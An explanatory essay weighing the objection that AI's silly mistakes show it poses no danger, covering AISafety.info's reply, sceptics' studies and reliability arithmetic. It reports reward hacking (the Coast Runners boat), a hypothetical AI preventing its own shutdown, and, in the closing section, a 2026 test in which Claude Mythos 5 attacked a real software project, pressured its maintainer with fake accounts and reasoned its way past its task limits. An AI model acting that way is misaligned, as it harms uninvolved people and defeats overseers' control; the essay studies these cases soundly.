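# "Current AI makes silly mistakes, so why worry?": the objection, AISafety.info's reply and the sceptics' answer

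## The objection and AISafety.info's reply

"Current AI makes silly mistakes, so why worry?" is a common objection to warnings about the dangers of advanced AI. A silly mistake is an error on a task that most people, often including children, find easy. The best-known examples come from large language models (LLMs), AI systems that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. People who raise the objection argue that a machine that can't manage such tasks can't be much of a threat. Those who warn about AI reply that the mistakes are weak evidence of what later systems will do, or even of what present ones can do on other tasks.

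Two of these mistakes became famous in 2024. Several chatbots answered "two" when asked how many Rs are in "strawberry". Google's AI Overviews, which puts an AI-written summary above the search results, recommended glue to keep cheese on pizza.

The strawberry error happens because an LLM receives text as numbers rather than letters. A separate program first cuts the text into chunks called tokens, most of them several letters long, and replaces each chunk with a number from a fixed list. If it cuts "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the model receives two numbers, neither of which shows the letters in its chunk. To count the Rs, the model must have learned from its training text how each chunk is spelled, and must then add up the Rs across the chunks.

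Tokens don't fully explain the mistake. A commenter on *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, remarked that the chatbot got "raspberry" and "loganberry" right. Those words also reach the model as tokens. Tokens therefore explain why a model has to rely on what it has learned about spelling, but not why it has learned the spelling of one word and not another.

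The glue advice had a different cause. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, traces it to a joke posted on Reddit, and traces the advice to eat at least one small rock a day to a satirical article in *The Onion*. According to Google's account, which Sarkar reproduces, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, hardly any serious web page dealt with the question, and the feature linked to one of the few sites that did. Sarkar calls the letter-counting failure "procedural" and the pizza and rock answers "contextual", meaning that the system failed to recognise satire or to apply common sense about food. The difference matters for the objection because advice to eat rocks is stronger evidence about a system's grasp of the world than a spelling error that comes from the format of the input.

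### Why the objection comes naturally

When a person fails at an easy task, we can usually infer that they would fail at harder ones too. Schneier and Sanders (2025) write in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that human errors come at the edge of what a person knows and cluster together, so someone who makes one calculus mistake will probably make others. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they tend to have some sense of what they don't know. Someone who is bad at calculus, for example, will often answer a calculus question with "I don't know". Teachers, employers and supervisors rely on these patterns. They would assume that a job applicant who cannot count the letters in a word cannot solve differential equations either.

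LLM errors do not follow that pattern. According to Schneier and Sanders, they occur at seemingly random times and are spread fairly evenly over subjects, so a model may be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones. The strawberry error only seems random, though. It occurs because the model processes text as tokens, and has nothing to do with how hard the task is for people. People also share some of these oddities. Schneier and Sanders point out that small changes in wording can swing answers in opinion polls as well as a chatbot's answers.

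This weakens the inference from failing at something easy to failing at something hard, and equally the inference from succeeding at something hard to succeeding at something easy. In Schneier and Sanders's example, a model that handles a hard business problem may still forget what money is. They conclude that AI should make decisions only where its actual abilities fit the job. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* draws the same contrast, saying that one skill can often predict similar skills in people but doesn't in AI.

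Viral blunders are also a biased sample, so they cannot show how often a system fails in ordinary use. Sarkar argues that people ask chatbots questions like "how many Rs are in strawberry" to get a funny wrong answer that they can share, and that a correct answer would disappoint them. Once a question has become a running joke, the answers that circulate are mostly wrong. The essay is about what the jokes do socially, and it interprets a set of collected examples without measuring error rates. Sarkar also reports a jibe that turns the joke into an argument, "How can AI take your job? It can't even spell strawberry!", and suggests that high-profile blunders may serve to undermine serious concerns.

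This argument has limits. Collecting examples selectively biases an estimate of how common mistakes are, but a mistake that someone went looking for is still a mistake. If the claim at issue is that a system understands ordinary words or ordinary food, one clean counterexample counts against it, however it was found.

### The argument in steps

The objection usually arrives as a single remark, and it is easier to judge when its premises stand apart:

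1. Current AI fails at easy tasks.
2. Whatever fails at easy tasks lacks the ability to be dangerous.
3. Future AI will be like current AI in this respect.

Together, these premises imply that AI poses no serious risk. Premises 1 and 2 alone imply only that *current* AI poses none. The conclusion about future AI depends on premise 3, which people tend to leave unstated.

Public Pressure's *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* is a typical example. It treats the mistake as a reminder that "AI isn't truly intelligent", and adds that people who know AI's limits can use it without worrying about it acting autonomously. But "AI" changes meaning between the evidence and the conclusion. Particular chatbots made the mistake in a particular year, while the reassurance covers AI in general, including systems that nobody had built yet. The jibe that AI can't spell, so it won't take your job, has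 the same problem, because the system that might take the job need not be the one that failed the spelling test.

An older version of the objection is more careful. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, which loosely adapts a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, has an imagined questioner say that AIs are not as smart as rats, let alone humans, and ask whether it is not "sort of early" to worry. The answer begins with "Maybe". Calling the worry "early" concedes that AI may change, so this objection does not need premise 3. It is about timing and needs a different reply. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* gives one in response to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because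 nobody could say in advance how long a defence would take. When to start worrying therefore depends on the preparation time as well as the date of the danger. The example favours the argument because the asteroid's arrival is certain and that of dangerous AI is not, but preparation time still matters when the danger is less likely.

### AISafety.info

AISafety.info is a question-and-answer website about the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos on AI safety, started it, and his team runs it with paid editors and volunteers. The site is also called Stampy, which is the name of its chatbot too. The chatbot searches a collection of AI safety texts and has an LLM summarise what it finds. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* warns that it will sometimes make things up.

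People write AISafety.info's articles, which numbered more than 300 by 2025. The editors draft in shared documents with space for other phrasings of the question, links to related questions, and notes. They keep revising after publication and invite outsiders to help. In the *Community Feedback Request*, the team asked readers to criticise two new introductions for the general public, a 16-minute read and a set of 14 short articles, and described both as "a frank presentation of our beliefs". The site thus openly takes a side in the dispute, though it undertakes to represent the major positions where AI safety researchers disagree.

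AISafety.info's subject is narrower than "AI risk" suggests. Its page *What is this site about?* limits the subject to dangers on the scale of human extinction, from future systems that can outsmart humans and that act in ways their designers and users did not intend, a problem known as misalignment. In an earlier version of the page, AISafety.info was blunter that it meant future systems, and named ChatGPT as an example of the existing systems it did *not* have in mind.

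PauseAI is a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Its *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* sends readers with doubts to an "Objections and responses" section on AISafety.info. The reply given here comes from several of that site's general texts, not from a single page on silly mistakes.

### The reply

AISafety.info makes three claims in reply. The first, that present errors do not show where AI is heading, counts against premise 3. The second, that AI skill is uneven, counts against premise 2. The third, that the danger lies in future systems, does not refute premise 1 but makes it mostly irrelevant.

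Part of AISafety.info's reply is that AI keeps learning to do things it once couldn't. *What can't AI do yet?*, a rough draft from the days of GPT-4, describes a "graveyard" of many tasks that people once thought impossible for AI, including speaking fluent English and making beautiful pictures. It advises people not to be confident that the next difference they find between humans and machines will last. Another introductory article gives a reason to expect further progress. Using figures from April 2025, AISafety.info estimated that spending on AI was growing 2.6 times a year and computing per dollar 1.35 times, which together give about 3.5 times as much computing power each year. By the same figures, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result threefold each year, bringing the effective growth to roughly tenfold.

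A list of tasks that AI once failed and can now do leaves out the tasks it still fails, and growth in what goes into a system does not guarantee that any particular mistake will go away. A bigger model that takes in the same tokens still does not receive individual letters. But the list does show that people have been bad at picking out permanent limits. That is enough to defeat premise 3 when someone merely assumes it, but not when someone argues for why the errors must persist. Researchers have proposed that AI cannot plan, that it only mixes known capabilities together, or that it isn't big enough yet, but AISafety.info concedes in its draft that none of these accounts explains the pattern of successes and failures very well. If so, nobody can tell from the strawberry error whether it marks a lasting limit or a passing one, which also weakens the case for confident optimism about progress.

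The claim about uneven skill starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks humans find very easy, such as walking, are often hard for AI, while tasks humans find hard, such as beating the world chess champion, can be easy for it. AISafety.info adds that the match between human and machine difficulty isn't perfect. Until recently, machines couldn't fold towels, though any child can learn to. This is a problem for premise 2, where "easy" means easy *for people*. People find walking easy because they come equipped for it, which has no bearing on what will be easy for a machine with a different history.

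The game of Go provides a counterexample to the general principle behind premise 2. It comes from If Anyone Builds It's *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, part of the online companion to a book that warns of extinction from AI. In November 2022 the program KataGo was among the best Go players in the world, human or machine. Researchers then found a predictable series of moves that made it blunder in a way that even amateurs would not, and two years later engineers still could not make it robust against such attacks. So failing at something easy does not show a lack of skill at something hard, though the Go case doesn't settle whether it shows a lack of the *particular* skills that would make a system dangerous. The same text mentions a Claude model that got stuck in loops while playing a simple Pokémon game, so both sides accept premise 1.

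AISafety.info's short introduction, *A case for AI safety*, grants that misalignment in today's AI is usually manageable, because people can dismiss a wrong recommendation or an inappropriate response. It argues that the stakes will rise as future systems become more capable. A chess program's goal is to win, but it can pursue that goal only by making legal moves. A system with more skill and more access to the world can pursue its goal in more ways, including ways nobody wanted. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The site gives the example of a superintelligence whose only goal is that its owner never runs out of coffee. It starts by ordering supplies, and eventually secures land and transport and prevents anyone from switching it off.

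One of the site's own examples looks like a silly mistake, much like the glue pizza, but it wasn't caused by a lack of skill. Researchers trained an AI on the boat-racing video game Coast Runners and rewarded it for its score. It learned to circle repeatedly, collecting power-ups, and never finished the race. This was a good way to score points, but the researchers had wanted something else. More ability would fix a miscount of the Rs in "strawberry", but it might only have helped the boat find a better loop. Whether a blunder is reassuring therefore depends partly on whether the system was unable to do the task or was doing a different one well.

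The claim about future systems is weak on its own. If no failure of today's AI can count against a warning about AI that does not exist yet, it is hard to say what evidence could. Together with the claim about direction, it implies that AI systems are changing quickly in ways that affect how dangerous they are, which people can check.

Even if all three claims are right, they only remove a reason for thinking that dangerous AI won't come, and do not prove that it is near or that it will come at all. Denying premise 2 implies only that a system which fails easy tasks *might* be dangerous, and denying premise 3 implies only that future systems *might* be different. To show a real prospect of extinction, AISafety.info has to argue separately, as it does in its longer introduction, that AI far smarter than humans may come soon, that its goals may conflict with human ones, and that it could win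 the conflict. Any of these further claims could be false even if the reply to the silly-mistakes objection is correct. AISafety.info acknowledges that some dissenters think human-level AI is many decades away, and that others expect people to control it like any other technology.

The reply shows that premise 3 needs support, not that it is false. A sceptic can try to support it by arguing that the mistakes come from something in how these systems learn that more computing power will not change.

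## What sceptics say the mistakes reveal

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes an argument of this kind in *Jagged Intelligence*, her June 2026 essay for The Yale Review. She acknowledges that AI can do impressive things, mentioning its gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but focuses on the pattern of its failures. If a system solves a problem in one wording but fails it in another that means the same to a person, it probably hasn't learned to solve the problem the way a person does.

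People draw at least three conclusions from failures like these: that current AI is not dangerous, that current methods will not lead to superintelligence, and that no AI will ever be dangerous. Evidence for one may not support another. For instance, a flaw in how LLMs learn might keep them from ever becoming superintelligent without making them safe today or ruling out another kind of AI that lacks the flaw.

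### Poor generalisation

Generalising means applying what one has learned to new cases. One of Mitchell's examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school-level word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count. In 2025 the researchers found that every model they tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals. A system that had merely learned to turn each number into a step of arithmetic would show this pattern, because it would do well until a problem included an irrelevant number.

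Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." The quote is from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), where Sutskever describes asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that one out, it brings back the first. Sutskever suspects that companies choose training tasks with the public tests in mind. He compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who practises for 100 and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then on variations of those.

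Training can also produce a high score through a shortcut that nobody intended. Mitchell describes a neural network from a 2018 paper that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct label and adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections to make that label more probable. This can strengthen the network's response to anything in the picture that helps to predict the label. Photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler, unlike photographs of benign ones, so training strengthened the network's response to rulers. If the test photographs come from the same sort of collection, the network still scores highly, because the shortcut fails only on photographs where a ruler doesn't help to predict cancer.

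A model may also have seen the test questions before. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Mitchell takes this as a strong sign that it had been trained on the older problems.

What these mistakes imply about superintelligence depends on whether current methods will always generalise poorly. Mitchell thinks the unevenness "arguably" comes from limits intrinsic to LLMs, which learn by passively predicting text, whereas people have bodies and desires and explore the world. She cites Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone will never come close to human intelligence. But developers now also train models on images and reward them for solving problems by trial and error, so LeCun and Browning's claim doesn't straightforwardly apply to the systems that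 people worry about today.

Sutskever's views support the claim that current methods will fall short, but give little support to the claim that no AI will be dangerous. He told Patel that making models a hundred times bigger would help but would not transform everything. He also believes that machines can learn to generalise as people do, because people are proof that it is possible, and his company, Safe Superintelligence, is trying to build a superintelligence that is safe.

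Mitchell doesn't say that AI is harmless either. In her essay, she counts AI's "most pressing dangers" among the things researchers still have to understand. The phrase "dangerous unknowns" in the essay's subtitle isn't evidence of her view, because she explains in her newsletter post *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"* that the journal chose the title and that she had suggested "The Nature of AI's Intelligence".

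### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, such as a test score, from competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. A person can fail a test despite having the ability, or pass without having it, so a single result doesn't prove whether they have it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who might fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confused her.

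Mitchell's group looked for this difference in AI models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). The study used puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test of general reasoning that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. AI models had already outscored people on ARC. The group used 480 simpler puzzles, each about one basic concept such as "inside and outside", and asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for both the finished grid and the rule in words. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the one the designers intended, a different rule that happened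 to fit the examples, or a wrong one.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The models received the grids as text, with a number standing for each colour. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer only by accident, since the numbers are arbitrary labels.

On puzzles in text form, o3 completed about 76% of the grids correctly, against 73% for people. But this score overstated its grasp of the rules, because about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. A stated rule might not reflect how a model reached its answer, so the researchers checked whether the grids followed from the rules, and they did in over 90% of the cases examined. When the same puzzles came as images, o3 completed only 29% of the grids but stated the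 intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, so the score understated its grasp of the rules. This is evidence against treating a silly mistake as proof that a model lacks the underlying ability.

The models in that study date from 2025. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five newer ones (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) on 400 of the original ARC puzzles. Besides completing the grid, each model had to do five things with the same rule: write a program that carries it out, judge which of five new pairs follow it, make up a new pair, repair a spoiled pair, and work back from an "after" grid to a possible "before". Someone who understood the rule should be able to do all of these. The models completed between 63% and 89% of the grids, but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made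 by hand, the models passed all five on 1% to 8%.

Those figures look worse than they are, because a model that passes each of five unrelated tests 80% of the time will pass all five only 33% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored between 74% and 85% on the individual tests, not far from its 84% on the standard task. A fairer comparison keeps the number of attempts the same. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had already passed everything, giving it each of the five tests once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when it was given a single test five times. The variety of tests mattered, but repetition alone would have exposed most of the failures. Much of what looks like missing understanding may therefore be poor reliability, meaning that the model sometimes fails at things it can do.

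Beger and colleagues also report that models frequently contradict a rule they have stated correctly, though how often depends on the task. When GPT-5.4 had written a correct program for the rule, it misclassified about 3% of pairs but failed in about 18% of its attempts to make up a new pair. Most of the models ran at a low reasoning setting. Claude fully passed 38% of the puzzles when it could reason at length before answering and 22% when it could not, so the scores are not the best these models can do.

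People also take shortcuts and stumble over reworded questions. The earlier study partly supports this, since people got 27% of the simple puzzles wrong and reached some of their right answers by unintended rules. They also saw the puzzles as pictures. People given only rows of numbers might notice the same accidental patterns that the models did, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are challenging the assumption that a high score means humanlike reasoning, which is a mistake whatever people would do with the numbers. That is a good answer to anyone who relies on the scores. But a sceptic who wants to show that models reason worse than people *under the same conditions* still needs results from people given only the numbers.

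The human evidence has other gaps. The researchers had no rules from people who got a puzzle wrong, and couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's right answers. The newer study has no human scores for its five tests. The group kept a handmade puzzle if at least one colleague other than its author could complete the grid, which doesn't show that an ordinary person would pass everything else.

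The evidence on altered questions is somewhat better for the sceptics. One team found that GPT-3 did as well as people on letter-string puzzles, which ask for analogies between short sequences of letters. Other researchers then changed the puzzles in ways that didn't affect people's performance, and both GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse. Those models are now old, but the result shows that people and models can get the same score on a test and respond very differently when it changes. The observation that everybody takes shortcuts doesn't explain that difference.

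These studies are a reason to distrust test scores, including those people cite when predicting that superintelligence is near. Mitchell recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. But superintelligence could still be coming even if one argument for it is weak. The studies also don't suggest that current AI is safe. A system that gets the right answers by the wrong rules is harder to trust in a new situation, because its record doesn't show what it will do there.

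### Unreliable tools and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus less on what models understand than on what people will let them do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Both changed a great deal, but electricity took decades to make factories more productive because owners first had to redesign them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and most slowly where mistakes could do serious harm.

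One reason is what they call the "capability-reliability gap", the difference between what a system can do and what it does reliably. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took over two decades because each move onto busier roads had to be safe. Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

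They also describe a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Like the network that responded to rulers, it relied on a shortcut, which here depended on a doctor having spotted the illness first.

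This argument gives the silly-mistakes objection its best support, because it holds even if a system that fails easy tasks has dangerous abilities, as long as people won't put the system in a position to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it. An AI has to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone gives it a major one, so its mistakes show up while they still do little harm, and companies and regulators have time to adapt.

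The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, while the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open a chatbot today. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Lawyers have since cited court cases that an AI made up, a typical hallucination. The group thinks the users who matter most are governments, armed forces and the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and already use their newest models in their own work.

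These figures show that people use fallible AI in serious work before anyone has shown that it is reliable there, but not that they have handed over the decisions. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan still chooses the treatment, and a count of users doesn't measure how often they follow the advice. The group's most striking example, that US officials may have used a chatbot to set tariffs in 2025, is a suspicion that the government denies. But Narayanan and Kapoor's own example partly supports their critics, because the internal tests didn't keep the sepsis tool out of hospitals, where it missed those cases.

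The two sides also disagree about where the danger would arise. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from putting it to use, so their argument is meant to hold even if the technology improves very fast. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself inside the companies that build it, sometime between 2027 and 2035. If that happened, slow adoption by hospitals and courts would offer little protection.

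Slow adoption therefore supports at most a limited version of the claim that current AI is not dangerous: in fields where errors have serious consequences and regulators are watching, accidents should come slowly enough for people to respond. It doesn't show that current methods will stall, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. They reject the usual idea of superintelligence for a different reason, that people can use AI to extend their own abilities and so need not fall behind it.

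"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't rule out dangerous AI. It discusses accidents, misuse, mass surveillance and growing inequality, but leaves out military AI, which it says needs a separate analysis. It calls catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero. The AI Futures Project objects that this uncertainty doesn't justify acting as if the risk were zero. It compares the attitude to that of people in early March 2020 who thought a COVID pandemic was too speculative to worry about.

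Slow adoption offers the least reassurance about misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that they meant their argument about slow adoption to apply to jobs and the economy. An attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it.

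## Whether a system that fails easy tasks can be dangerous

The silly-mistakes objection depends on the premise that a system that fails at easy tasks isn't capable enough to be dangerous. This would be reasonable if intelligence were a single quantity, like height, because a system that ranked below a child on one task would then rank below the child overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence is not a single quantity, though people discussing AI often assume that it is.

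### Intelligence without a single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Measuring this with one number would require listing the types of task, weighting them and combining the results, and there is no principled way to choose the weights. Two about equally plausible schemes might give the same system very different scores. A single score would still be informative if different skills always went together, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the links are weak between species and, to some extent, within them.

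Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its makeup and history differ so much from ours. They expect it to combine superhuman skill with errors that few people would make. Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, already do this. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but the program mislabels it. Critics have taken this as proof that the programs never learned what the labels mean. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave in 2019 after running experiments, which is that the alteration changes features that people can't see but the program consistently uses. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people have blind spots too. They fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

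The same argument limits what AI enthusiasts can conclude from a single success. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but even if those scores correlate with wider abilities in people, they need not in machines.

By 2026, AI had become good enough at mathematics to affect careers at the top of the field. Gowers (2026) recounts in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Jacob Tsimerman announced, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman saw little future for the kind of research he liked and was also very worried about the dangers of AI. Yet in the 2026 tests by Beger and colleagues, GPT-5.4 sometimes failed to make up an example of a puzzle rule it had already programmed correctly. Most people would expect anyone who can write the program to find the example easy.

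The sceptic still has a partial reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument. Athletic ability has no single right measure either, but somebody who can't climb a flight of stairs is unlikely to win a marathon. Skills can be correlated even when nobody can combine them into one score, and only testing can show how strongly they are correlated in AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim only that failure on one task, or on a small range of tasks, proves little by itself. What a failure implies about danger depends on whether the dangerous activity needs the same skill. Miscounting letters has little to do with breaking into computers, but losing track of the goal halfway through a long job matters for almost any ambitious task, harmful or not.

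They doubt that AI will outdo people at virtually every intellectual task, which is also awkward for those who warn about superintelligence. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ. But a system needn't be better at everything to be dangerous. They endorse the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people with too narrow an idea of intelligence may miss the signs of a highly capable system that thinks in unfamiliar ways.

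### How much reliability harm requires

A system can have every skill that a harmful act needs and still fail because it makes a mistake. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025), who studies attacks on AI systems, recalls a 2019 dinner at which OpenAI gathered researchers to discuss its new model, GPT-2. He went to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. He now thinks he was right, but for the wrong reason, since GPT-2 did no damage only because it was too incompetent. Incompetence can therefore make a system safe, but how much it takes depends on the kind of harm.

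If a plan has 100 steps that must all succeed, and a system gets each step right 99% of the time, the whole plan has about a 37% chance of working (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

Other harms need only one success in many tries. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 60 attempts succeeds is about 95% (1 − 0.95^60). A fraudster could therefore make use of a tool that would be too unreliable for most employers.

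Phishing is a harm of this kind. An attacker sends messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Convincing messages used to take hours or days of research on each victim, so they were only worth sending to valuable targets. Carlini expects LLMs to do the research and writing for a tiny fraction of the cost. The scheme could then be profitable even if most of the messages failed.

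Both calculations assume that the steps or attempts are independent, that the system doesn't correct its errors and that nobody detects what is going on. Relaxing these assumptions can change the results a great deal:

- **Error correction** helps the system. If it notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, 99% per step becomes 99.9%, and the 100-step plan goes from a 37% chance to a 90% chance.
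- **Detection** helps the defenders. If each failed attempt carries a 10% chance that somebody stops the attacker for good, the chance of ever succeeding falls from 95% to about 34%.
- **Dependence** can work either way. A "5% chance" might mean that each attempt has a small chance of its own, or that there is a 5% chance that the method works at all, in which case 60 attempts are no better than one. In a long plan, though, mistakes that bunch together in a few bad runs leave more of the other runs free of mistakes, which raises the chance of success above 37%.

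Errors therefore protect people best against long plans that allow only one try, and much less against harms that somebody can attempt repeatedly with little effort. Even a long plan becomes likely to succeed if failure has no consequences and the plan can be tried again. Five independent attempts at the plan with a 37% chance of success give about a 90% chance of at least one success.

### What hallucinations reveal

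Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think some mistakes are themselves a reason to worry, not just a weakness that might keep a system from doing harm. They argue this about hallucinations in *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Their example is a legal brief. The briefs in a model's training text cite court cases by party names, volume number, court and year. They practically never contain the sentence "I don't know the relevant case law, sorry". Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. If the model can't predict which case that will be, it does best by spreading probability over text that looks like a citation. When somebody later asks it for a brief, it uses those same probabilities and can produce a well-formed citation of a case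 that never existed, which is closer to what lawyers write than an admission of ignorance would be.

Asking the model to admit ignorance may not help. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it then produces something like the writing of a lawyer who is willing to say "I don't know" but knows the precedents and so never needs to. Their only claim about the model's internal workings is that training somehow produced this tendency. They call the specific machinery "anyone's guess" and don't claim that the model wants to imitate lawyers. Developers also train models in other ways, which could in theory cure the habit, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that in practice, training models to satisfy users made them flatter people while they went on hallucinating.

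They conclude that hallucination is both a limitation and a misalignment, because the user wanted a usable brief and training favoured text that sounds like a confident lawyer. A critic could reply that the model just lacks skill: it has no reliable information about the cases and is bad at detecting that gap. If every output the user didn't want counts as misalignment, then so does miscounting the Rs in "strawberry", and calling an error misalignment is no longer a reason for alarm.

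The two errors differ, however. Training rewards the correct number of Rs, and the model fails to produce it. With the legal brief, the model is doing what training favoured, because training rewards a confident style even where the knowledge is missing, just as the boat earned points by circling and never finished the race.

Several tests could help distinguish lack of skill from misalignment. One is to show the model its own citation in a new conversation and ask whether the case exists. If it usually identifies the case as invented, ignorance doesn't fully explain the original citation. Another is to reward "I don't know" in training without teaching the model any more law. A sharp fall in hallucinations would suggest that the old rewards were largely responsible. Errors from lack of skill should also become rarer in more capable models, and there is no obvious reason for them all to favour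 the same outcome.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that hallucinations hold AI back. Building a moon rocket takes long chains of reasoning with very few errors, and a model that makes things up is bad at that. They don't know whether a remedy needs a new kind of AI or just one clever idea, but they think AI could cross a critical threshold once somebody finds it. A small improvement in reliability could have a large effect on long plans. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a plan of 1,000 steps almost never works, but at 99.9% it works about 37% of the time.

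### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute ran such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

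Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 90% chance of including at least one such action. The rate applies to those permissive conditions, not to ordinary use.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the institute's researchers, bears on the difference between lack of skill and misalignment. The researchers replayed the incident in simulation. In a long task, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet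 was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about its situation. When asked with about four additions in the summary, the model said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and was outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Mythos 5's justifications included something close to a silly mistake. It often inferred that the software project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file meant for an AI coding assistant. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file is no evidence either way.

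Järviniemi and colleagues doubt that lack of skill explains these errors. Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than less capable Anthropic models did, and every justification the researchers classed as invalid supported continuing the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the bias is probably towards completing the assigned task.

The comparison with weaker models is better evidence than the one-sidedness of the errors. The one-sidedness is partly to be expected because the maintainer really was a person, so models had good arguments available for that conclusion and only bad ones for the opposite. Repeating the test with a simulated target, and giving the model a reason to stop if the target is simulated, would show whether the errors still favour whichever conclusion lets the task continue.

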